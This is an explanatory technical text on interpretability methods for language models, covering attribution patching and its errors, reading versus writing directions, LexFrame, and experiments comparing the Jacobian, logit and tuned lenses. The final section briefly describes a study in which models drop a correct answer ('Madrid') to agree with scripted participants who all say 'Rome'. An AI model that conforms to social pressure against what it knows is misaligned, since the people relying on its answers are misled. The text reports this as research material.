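Let $m(h)$ be an output measure, such as a logit difference, written as a function of the residual stream $h$ at one layer and position. The directional derivative along $v$ is the rate at which $m$ changes as we start to add $v$:

$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, m(h+\alpha v)\right|_{\alpha=0} = v^\top \nabla_h m.$$

The derivative of the output along a direction $v$ is the slope at zero of the plot of output against steering strength. If this slope is 0.4 for the French direction, adding $0.5v$ should raise the logit difference by about 0.2.

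The backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, so it gives the gradient $\nabla_h m$ at every layer and position. A researcher can then screen 10,000 directions at one layer and position with 10,000 dot products and no further runs of the model. A different output measure requires another backward pass.

The gradient also accounts for the final normalisation's divisor, which direct logit attribution holds fixed. Under RMSNorm, with $u$ the logit-difference direction and $d$ the number of dimensions,

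$$\nabla_h \frac{u^\top h}{s(h)} = \frac{u}{s(h)} - \frac{u^\top h}{d\, s(h)^3}\, h.$$

In the earlier example with three components and a final state of $(3, 0)$, this gradient is $(0, 0.47)$. The components' predicted effects are 0, 0.47 and −0.47, close to their true direct effects of 0, 0.52 and −0.48. Their shares under a fixed divisor were 0.94, 0.47 and 0.

Attribution patching uses the same idea to estimate the result of activation patching. If the patch changes an activation from $a$ to $a'$, the estimate is

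$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)^\top \nabla_a m.$$

For a patch along $v$ alone, the gradient estimate of the effect is the change in the projection times the directional derivative. If the directional derivative is 0.4, patching the Rome prompt's projection from 2 to 6 should change the logit difference by about $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that this method is input times gradient, an older method, under a new name.

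In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) give the example of Chinchilla 70B, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Exact patching needs a separate run to measure the effect of each one. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

### A case in which the linear estimate fails

Suppose an attention head at "is" divides its attention between "Paris" and one other token. Attending only to "Paris" would add 2 to the logit difference in favour of " French", and no later component responds to changes in the head's output. The attention score of "Paris" is 6 higher than the other token's, so the softmax gives it 0.998 of the attention. Patching the head's query changes that gap to −2, which cuts the attention on "Paris" to 0.119. The logit difference falls by $2 \times (0.998 - 0.119) = 1.76$.

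At a gap of 6, however, the softmax is saturated. Its slope is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of $2 \times 0.0025 \times 8 = 0.04$.

| How the change is estimated | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the original activation | −0.04 |
| Gradient and curvature at the original activation | −0.20 |
| Gradient averaged over five points between the two activations | −1.77 |
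| Attention recomputed exactly, gradient used for everything after it | −1.76 |
| Actual change | −1.76 |

Kramár and colleagues use the exact recomputation in their improved method, AtP\*. They combine the patched query or key with the original activations, compute the new attention weights, and multiply the change in these weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

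The averaged gradient in the table comes from integrated gradients, the method Nguyen used to score prompt tokens:

$$\hat\Delta = (a'-a)^\top\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_a m\big(a + t_k(a'-a)\big),$$

where the $t_k$ are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. With enough points this gives the exact effect, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. But each activation then needs its own path. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a faster version that moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other and scores all components together. That version is still an approximation, however many points it uses.

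The output can saturate too. Suppose " French" has a probability of 0.999 and a patch lowers its logit by 8. Its log-probability falls by 1.38, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.008. A logit difference avoids this problem because it doesn't pass through the softmax.

Gradient estimates can also be far off when later layers nearly cancel a component's direct effect. If a component has a direct effect of 5 and later layers contribute −4.5 in response, the total effect is 0.5. Overestimating the later layers' response by 10% would shrink the estimated total to 0.05. To find such components, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In Pythia 12B, this greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that attribution patching had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5 and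 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

Normalisation can make the gradient's estimate wrong when a patch replaces a whole state. Replacing $(3, 0)$ with $(0, 3)$ in the earlier example leaves both the divisor and the logit difference unchanged, yet the full gradient predicts a rise of 1.41. Holding the divisor fixed gives the correct estimate, 0. Kramár and colleagues think fixing the divisor probably helps when patching the residual stream, but they left testing this to future work.

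### How close the estimates come to full patching

Kramár and colleagues used attribution patching as a filter, ranking all components by estimated effect and then patching them one by one from the top. In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this method found the most influential components with less compute than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups. In one detailed comparison, most of the further improvement came from the attention correction.

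An estimate that is too high wastes only one run, but a component whose estimate is too low may never be tested. They therefore also patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be. They recommend exact patching for whole layers because larger changes are less likely to have linear effects, which is also a reason for caution with strong steering.

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared gradient estimates with exact patching as ways to find circuits. They scored the connections between components, kept the top-scoring ones, and replaced everything else with activations from another prompt. The table shows how far the circuit's share of the full model's logit difference was from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is best. They used five points for the averaged gradients.

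| Task and model | Random scores | Exact patching | Attribution patching | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Surprisingly, a gradient approximation beat exact patching on the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did badly partly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when thousands are replaced together. The benchmark therefore shows that gradients are good at choosing circuits, but it doesn't show that they estimate individual effects accurately. Averaged gradients did best overall. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries did particularly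 well by combining methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimated and true individual effects more directly. They averaged the error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction for curvature. To second order, the error of attribution patching is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = a'-a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. Computing this term takes only one extra backward pass.

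| Task and model | Attribution patching | One curvature correction | Five smaller corrections | Gradient averaged over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Names, Pythia 410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow to run |

One correction made the Pythia estimates worse because the changes were too large for a second-order approximation. Splitting the change into five steps fixed this. On Gemma, both refined methods have an error of about 41%, which is harder to explain because they should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. Either this function is unusually jagged or something other than curvature makes the estimates differ from the patching results.

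Such errors can distort rankings. GPT-2's head 4.11 had the seventh-largest effect under exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging a component when its curvature term is more than 0.3 times its estimated effect. This test would flag the attention example above, where the ratio is 4, although one correction would not fix that estimate. On Pythia 410M, the test caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

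A few exact measurements may be a better use of compute. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that a few components account for most of attribution patching's error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. It therefore measures a few components exactly and uses their errors to correct the rest. Some exact patching is needed anyway to check whether gradients work in a new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.09 between attribution patching's estimates and the real effects in a robot-control model that takes images and instructions.

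### The direction to read and the direction to add

The gradient of a token's logit is the direction that raises that logit fastest per unit length, but adding it may raise other logits too. Suppose the final state has two dimensions, the divisor is fixed at 1, and the unembedding rows for " French" and " français" are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The gradient for " French" is its row, $(1, 1)$. Adding $(1, 1)$ raises " French" by 2 and " français" by 1, while adding $(1, 0)$ raises " French" by 1 and doesn't change " français". So the model computes the " French" logit from the state's component along $(1, 1)$, but $(1, 0)$ is the better direction to add if only " French" should change.

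*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proves a general version of this for the final state. For the concept of male versus female, the reading direction $\bar\gamma$ is the direction shared by differences between unembedding rows, such as "queen" minus "king". Projecting a final state onto $\bar\gamma$ gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king", up to a positive factor.

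The writing direction $\bar\lambda$ comes from differences between final states for contexts such as "She is the monarch of England," and "He is the monarch of England,". Adding it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king", but does not change the odds between "king" and its French equivalent, "roi". This requires $\bar\lambda$ to be perpendicular to the reading direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender. In the example above, $(1, 0)$ is likewise perpendicular to the row for " français".

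Suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find, so Park and colleagues convert one direction into the other:

$$\bar\lambda \propto \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the unembedding rows over the vocabulary. The inverse shrinks the parts of the reading direction along which words vary a lot, since a step along those parts would change many logits. The formula assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated across randomly chosen words, and it is one of several choices that the theory allows.

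A linear probe's weights are also a reading direction, so Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that adding them to the state is a kind of type error. They propose dual steering, which adds the probe to the probability-weighted average of the unembedding rows and then finds the state that produces this new average. For small steps, this means multiplying the probe by the inverse covariance of the rows, with each token weighted by its current probability, so the best direction to add depends on the context. In Gemma-3-4B, they steered the next word of a sentence about costs to US taxpayers, which stopped after "to build and", towards third-person verbs. Adding the probe gave probability to the unrelated word "to" partway through the steering, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

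### Why a fixed lens cannot follow the gradient

Both of these theories apply only to the final state. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, extend the distinction to earlier layers. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the normalised final state with respect to the state at an earlier layer. The reading and writing directions for token $t$ are then

$$b_t = J^\top (w_t - \bar w), \qquad s_t = J^{+} W_U^{+} e_t.$$

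Here $w_t$ is the token's unembedding row, $\bar w$ is the average row, $e_t$ has a 1 for the token and 0 elsewhere, and $^+$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that may not have one. The reading direction $b_t$ is the gradient of the token's centred logit. The writing direction $s_t$ is the smallest change whose first-order effect comes closest to raising only that token's logit. Because the later layers attend to the rest of the prompt, both directions depend on it.

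A lens uses the same direction for a token in every prompt, which limits how well it can match these gradients. Let $\hat b_1, \dots, \hat b_n$ be the token's gradients in $n$ contexts, each scaled to length 1, and let $r$ be the lens's direction, also of length 1. The average cosine between them is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r^\top \hat b_i = r^\top \bar b \le \lVert \bar b \rVert,$$

with $\bar b$ the mean of the gradients. The squared length of $\bar b$ is the average cosine over all pairs of gradients. As $n$ grows, this approaches what Gu and colleagues call the coherence, $\kappa$, the average cosine between gradients from different texts. No fixed direction can therefore do better than $\sqrt{\kappa}$, even one that averages gradients over a large corpus.

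At mid-depth, the bound was 0.30 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 in OLMo3-7B. The gradients for the same token in two different texts therefore had an average cosine of about 0.1. After layer 16 of OLMo3's 32 layers, the logit lens's direction was on average 75 degrees from the gradient. The bound applies only to directions, so a trained lens can still predict the model's output well.

Gu and colleagues' own readout, LexFrame, runs the state through the model's remaining layers but limits how it can use the context. Order 0 replaces attention with a linear estimate of its typical output. Order 1 lets the state attend to earlier positions, but those positions no longer exchange information. Each higher order allows one more round of exchange, and with no limit the readout is the model's output. In both models, the order-1 gradients at mid-depth had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the model's own gradients.

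LexFrame also comes much closer than the logit lens to the model's final prediction. Its KL divergence from the model's output, averaged over layers, was 0.16 and 0.15 nats at order 1, compared with 29.06 and 5.66 for the logit lens. When OLMo3 continued "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian", the order-1 readout ranked that word first at layer 16. Among the layers listed, the logit lens did so only at layer 24.

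Layer 16 may not have contained the answer yet, because LexFrame uses the later layers' MLPs and can retrieve a fact that the model hasn't retrieved by that point. In the earlier question about the colour of the planet named after a god, it could give "red" from a state in which the model had identified only Mars. The tuned lens has a similar problem, but it uses a shortcut learned from the model's outputs, whereas LexFrame uses the model's own computation.

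### Tests of steering and attribution

To compare directions for steering, Gu and colleagues tried to make the model's second most likely token overtake the first. They moved one state in steps of up to its own length and stopped when the prediction changed. They then measured how much the distribution over the other tokens had changed, and counted a change below 0.1 nats as clean. Each cell lists the number for SmolLM3 first, then OLMo3. The Jacobian lens is built from averaged gradients.

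| Direction added | Predictions changed | Change in other tokens (nats) | Clean changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.69, 0.81 | 0.20, 0.22 | 0.49, 0.57 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.37, 0.32 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| LexFrame order 1, reading | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.61, 0.64 |
| LexFrame order 1, writing | 0.89, 0.95 | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.71, 0.82 |
| Full model, reading | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.63, 0.67 |
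| Full model, writing | 0.90, 0.97 | 0.11, 0.06 | 0.73, 0.85 |

The writing directions changed about as many predictions as the gradients, with a third to a half of the side effects. In another test, Gu and colleagues moved a state by a tenth of its length to promote a chosen token. Moving it along the full model's writing direction raised that token's logit more than any other token's in 98% and 100% of cases, compared with 56% and 79% for the gradient.

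A gradient doesn't measure how much of a token the state contains either. The dot product of the state and the gradient had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.02 with the centred logit. This dot product measures the effect of making the whole state longer, and the later normalisations undo most of that effect. For the same reason, a gradient would probably predict almost no effect from setting the whole state to zero, even though that is a drastic change.

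For attribution, they removed what one layer, attention block or MLP added at a position, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the predicted token's centred logit. The table gives the correlation between this change and each estimate.

| Estimate | Whole layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (direct attribution) | 0.08, 0.14 | 0.13, 0.18 | 0.04, 0.12 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.12, 0.15 | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.12 |
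| LexFrame order 1, linear | 0.57, 0.62 | 0.67, 0.75 | 0.58, 0.64 |
| Full gradient (attribution patching) | 0.62, 0.68 | 0.75, 0.84 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| LexFrame order 1, with and without the component | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.79, 0.85 | 0.88, 0.90 |

Direct attribution captured very little of the measured effect, which fits the earlier evidence that much of a component's influence passes through later layers. This version of direct attribution used the intermediate state's divisor instead of the final state's. That could have lowered the correlations somewhat, but they probably wouldn't have been near 0.6 even with the final state's divisor.

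The gradient did nearly as well as LexFrame for attention but much worse for MLPs, so the later layers' response to MLP outputs seems to be far from linear. LexFrame's advantage for MLPs is not surprising, since it reruns an approximate version of the later layers with and without the component, which is closer to intervening than to predicting the effect of an intervention.

The method also takes nearly as much compute as an intervention. Reading all $L$ layers of one text at order 1 takes about as much compute as $L+1$ forward passes, or 33 for OLMo3, while the logit lens needs one pass and some matrix multiplications. Computing the writing direction is slower still, and took Gu and colleagues 30 rounds of forward and backward passes in the steering test. They tested only two models, on Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, the order-1 readout's divergence from the model's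 output rose from 0.16 to 0.25 nats in SmolLM3 and from 0.15 to 0.18 in OLMo3.

### A gradient test of two-step recall

A gradient can also serve as the direction of an intervention. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested whether a model completing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" first recalls Stevie Wonder and then uses what it knows about his mother. They measured recall as the log-probability that the logit lens assigns to the first token of "Stevie Wonder" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Replacing a different song with "Superstition" raised this score in up to 71% of cases in LLaMA-2 7B and 78% in the 70B model, which was good evidence for the first step.

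For the second step, they moved the state $x$ along the gradient of the recall score $R$:

$$x(\alpha) = x + \alpha \nabla_x R.$$

They then checked whether the model's output became more like its output on the direct prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If $C$ measures the similarity of the two outputs, its derivative at $\alpha = 0$ is $\nabla_x C^\top \nabla_x R$. The test therefore measures whether the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

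Over 45,595 prompts, the derivative was positive in 64% of cases at the best layer of the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model. In a model with random weights it was positive about half the time. The share was much higher for some kinds of question. For example, it exceeded 80% in all three models when the task was to name the president of a country identified by its anthem. The test records only the sign of the derivative, so a negligible improvement in similarity counts as much as a large one.

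A model may be able to answer some prompts without the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) notes that a model can answer correctly because the song and the answer often appear together in its training data. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps follow the order of the layers. This matters because Yang and colleagues changed only one layer at a time.

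The choice of direction could also explain the modest results. The gradient of a logit lens score is the direction that most increases the lens's score for "Stevie Wonder", which may differ from the direction later layers use to identify him. In the models Gu and colleagues tested, the lens's directions were far from the model's own gradients in the middle layers. If the same is true of LLaMA-2, the test could miss cases where the model uses the singer's identity to find his mother.

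## What does the Jacobian lens measure, and how does it compare with the other lenses?

The Jacobian lens is made from gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output on one prompt. Like other lenses, it applies the same map to every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find concepts that a model could output as words, including ones that it uses to reach an answer but never outputs.

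### An average of many gradients

The Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the final state at position $t'$ with respect to the state after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final state changes as the $j$-th number of the earlier state grows. The lens averages this matrix over prompts, positions and later positions:

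$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Under RMSNorm, the Jacobian lens ranks each token $w$ by the dot product of the state with the vector $v_w = J_\ell^\top(\gamma \odot W_U[w])$, which Gurnee and colleagues call the token's lens vector.

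Like the tuned lens's matrix, $J_\ell$ can undo a change of coordinates. In the earlier example, a middle layer stored "French" as $(0, 3)$. If the later layers only swap the two numbers, $J_\ell$ swaps them too, so the Jacobian lens gives " French".

Averaging shrinks effects that occur only in a particular kind of prompt. Suppose adding the France direction raises the logit of " Paris" at a rate of 2, but only in the 1% of contexts that ask for a capital, and raises the logit of " France" at a rate of 0.3 in half of all contexts. The average rates are 0.02 and 0.15, so the lens ranks " France" above " Paris" for this direction. A single gradient from a question about capitals would have ranked " Paris" higher.

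Gurnee and colleagues fitted the lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence requires one forward pass, then one backward pass for every number in the residual stream. The $i$-th backward pass starts from the sum of the $i$-th number over all final positions and gives the $i$-th row of the matrix for every layer at once. A stream of 4,096 numbers therefore requires about 4.1 million short backward passes. Researchers fit the lens once per model. Reading a state then takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

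On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a Jacobian lens computed from only ten sequences did better than the logit and tuned lenses on tests of intermediate concepts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) used 25 sequences for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. A rough version for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters used four sequences and took about an hour on eight GPUs.

The published code differs slightly from the formula. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each sequence, whose activations are unusual. If all sequences have the same length, the sum differs from an average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the end, because including the last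 layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

### Effects on tokens that come later

Nanda uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why later positions matter. The model retrieves facts about Jordan at his name, before the word "sport" appears. The next token there is " plays", so a change along a basketball direction hardly affects its score. But the change can raise the score of " basketball" several tokens later, after attention carries the information to "of". The Jacobian lens includes this later effect, so it can rank " basketball" highly at "Jordan".

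A token's high rank therefore means that the state, on average, makes that token more likely now or later. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the effect can come later by telling Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might be present in its activations and asking what it noticed. When they added the lens vector for "lightning" during the user's message, the model first produced the word at the point in its answer where it reported the thought.

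The evidence is mixed on how much of the lens's performance depends on later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions that count only effects at the same position or only effects at later ones, and describe the results as fairly consistent. Nanda reads the same results differently. He notes that the same-position version did only slightly better than the logit lens, and credits later tokens with the rest of the advantage. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7 per prompt, the same-position version 17.1 and the later-positions version 15.0. In that model, same-position effects were enough for most of the performance.

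### Swapping one concept for another

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the answer depends on it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state. Let $V$ have the two lens vectors as its columns, and let $\sigma$ exchange two numbers:

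$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Suppose the vector for "spider" is $(1, 0, 0)$, the vector for "ant" is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the state is $(2.3, 0.4, 5)$. The state contains 2 units of the "spider" vector and 0.5 of the "ant" vector. Swapping these amounts gives $(1.7, 1.6, 5)$. The third number stays the same because neither vector extends in that direction. Projecting the original state onto the "ant" vector would give 1.7 instead of 0.5, because the two vectors overlap. The pseudo-inverse $V^+$ corrects for this overlap.

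Making this swap at every position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, with a random replacement from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8", so the swap could be changing the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors of the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the answer from them.

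A concept can also appear in the lens's readout without affecting the model's current task. For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the accompanying question. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The language's name appeared in the readout about as often in every task. So even a lens built from causal effects can't show whether the current output depends on a concept, because it averages over many uses of the concept that the current prompt may not involve.

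### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The prompts included questions like the one about spiders, multi-step arithmetic, rhymes that the model had to plan, and translation. For each prompt, they took the concept's best rank over all layers at one chosen position. They then combined the hit rates at many rank thresholds into one score.

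| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the intermediate concept highly | second | worst | best on all six sets |
| KL divergence after removing the concept's vector, multi-step questions | about half the Jacobian lens's | about half the Jacobian lens's | largest |
| Changing the answer by swapping two vectors | less often | less often | most often |
| Agreement with the model's next-token distribution | in between at most layers | best | worst |

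The Jacobian lens recovered concepts only modestly better than the logit lens in multi-step factual questions and an association task, but much better on the other four sets. Nanda points out that taking the best rank over all layers favours the logit lens, because intermediate concepts often remain in the late layers, where the logit lens works well. Someone reading the middle layers would see a larger difference.

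That fits a direct comparison of the lenses' readouts at different depths. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, no two lenses agreed and none gave meaningful results. From roughly 38% to 58% of the way through the model, the Jacobian lens started to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly missed. The two readouts then converged, and in the last few layers all three lenses showed the next token.

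The removal test is weaker evidence than the swaps, because KL divergence doesn't show whether the change in output was related to the concept. A successful swap produces a particular new answer, so it is harder to explain as general damage to the model.

The Jacobian lens agrees poorly with the next token because it averages over later tokens, so it often ranks words highly that have no chance of coming next. This may also explain why its vectors disturbed other tokens more than the logit lens's did in Gu and colleagues' steering tests, which measured only the next token.

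### How much of a concept do the lens vectors capture?

The swaps show that lens vectors can change an answer, but another representation of the same concept might work equally well. For comparison, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each concept without the lens, by taking the model's activation after "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this vector as a sum of 16 lens vectors with positive weights. The sum accounted for only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

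They asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped its choice for another sport that was not among its ten most likely answers. Swapping with the raw lens vectors brought the new sport into the top five answers in 88% of cases. Swapping with the lens-aligned part of the concept vectors did so in 59% of cases, and swapping with the remaining part did so in 5%.

The experiment gave all these changes the same size. The lens-aligned part has 6.5% of the variance and so about a quarter of the vector's length, which means that equalizing the sizes made it almost four times as strong relative to the rest as it naturally is. The result therefore shows that lens-aligned directions have much more influence per unit of length, but not that they account for most of the concept vector's influence at its normal size.

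The task also favours the lens, because the model has to say the same word that the lens vector promotes. A second experiment avoids this by using two-step questions, where the answer differs from the concept. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over several prompts that implied the same unstated concept, and again split the average into a lens-aligned part and a remainder. Swapping the lens-aligned part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 60% for raw lens vectors. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which is still a considerable share.

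They then repeated the swaps of the remaining part while holding the concept's lens coordinates at their ordinary values. The success rate on the two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%, so most of this part's influence seems to pass through the lens vectors in later layers. The rate in the naming task fell to zero, but this is weaker evidence because a word's lens coordinate largely determines its logit near the end of the model. Holding that coordinate fixed would keep the word out of the answer whatever route the swap's influence took.

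### When an averaged gradient equals linear regression

The tuned lens is also a linear map, and an alternative to averaging gradients is to fit a linear regression from earlier states to later ones. Nanda argues that the two methods measure different things. Regression predicts what the final state will contain when an earlier state represents basketball, including whatever later layers usually compute from it. The gradient measures how the final state changes when the basketball direction grows by a tiny amount, which is too little to trigger most of that later computation.

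Yan and colleagues show that under certain conditions the two give exactly the same matrix. If the state $h$ follows a normal distribution and the output is a smooth function $f(h)$, then by a result known as Stein's lemma

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. If the conditions held, Nanda's distinction would disappear, at least for a regression that predicted the same average of later states.

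However, real activations are not normally distributed. Suppose the amount of a basketball feature is 0 in 95% of contexts and 4 in the rest, and later layers respond only to the amount above 3. The output is 0 with slope 0 when the feature is absent, and 1 with slope 1 when it is present, so the average gradient is 0.05. A regression line through the two points has a slope of $1/4 = 0.25$, because it measures the total change in output between the feature's two values.

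The theorem also treats the final state as a function of one earlier state, but the final state depends on other positions in the text too. Suppose the output is $y = 0.5h + 2c$, where $c$ comes from another position. The gradient with respect to $h$ is 0.5. If $h$ has variance 1 and its covariance with $c$ is 0.4, regressing $y$ on $h$ alone gives a coefficient of $0.5 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.3$. The gradient and the coefficient differ even when $h$ and $c$ are normally distributed, because the coefficient includes effects of the surrounding text that are only correlated with $h$. This supports Nanda's view that the gradient is closer to a causal measure.

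Yan and colleagues measured the errors from nonlinearity and non-normal activations in Qwen3-8B and found that both shrank towards the final layer. Yan and colleagues suggest that the large errors in early layers explain why the Jacobian lens fails there. Another possible explanation is that early layers contain few concepts that the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues leave both explanations open.

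### Replication on an open model

Anthropic asked Nanda for a public review, and he and two collaborators repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The readout results held up for translation and for recognising misspelled words, and so did the intervention results for translation. Nanda also counts the association experiment as a success despite its low scores, because the test accepted only one word and related words ranked well. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of the weaker model or a mistake in the setup.

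The results on the factual questions were ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. A model might represent both "France" and "Paris" with a general French direction, and add a second direction for "country" or "capital". Swapping France for another country would then change the answer without any second reasoning step. The difference in timing counts against this explanation in Sonnet 4.5, but the Qwen experiment can't rule it out.

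Nanda finds the main claims convincing and expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour, but less so for confirming them. He expects it to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, partly because averaging over ordinary text is a crude way to find a direction. He thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing a lens vector takes away only part of the concept, and making the intervention stronger to compensate also increases the effect of the vector's error.

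### A pre-registered comparison with control entities

Ni and Zou tested the lens under stricter conditions in their study of models that give in to a majority. For each model, they chose the layers and hypotheses using separate development data and registered them before collecting the test results. In their setup, a model might first answer "Madrid" when completing a statement about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted participants then all say "Rome", and the model answers again. Ni and Zou wanted to know whether a model that now says "Rome" still represents Spain, which nobody has mentioned.

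The table gives the hit@100 for the unstated country, city or university minus the hit@100 for the control. The last column compares ranks without the cut-off at 100.

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Which lens separates target from control better without the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 | Jacobian |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 | neither |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 | logit, slightly |
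| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 | Jacobian |

The Jacobian lens looks far better in three models with the cut-off, but keeps that advantage in only one of them without it. In Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, the logit lens also placed the target well above the control, but usually outside the top 100. The Jacobian lens would still help a researcher who reads only the top-ranked tokens, but might not help one who compares a known target with a control.

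The choice of layers also affects the comparison. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou picked layers where the Jacobian lens had beaten the logit lens on development data, so those results show only that an existing advantage persisted. They chose Gemma's layers without looking at the logit lens, and predicted that the two lenses would not differ. Gemma is therefore the fairest test, and the Jacobian lens led there by 0.19 with a cut-off of 100 but only 0.07 with a cut-off of 500.

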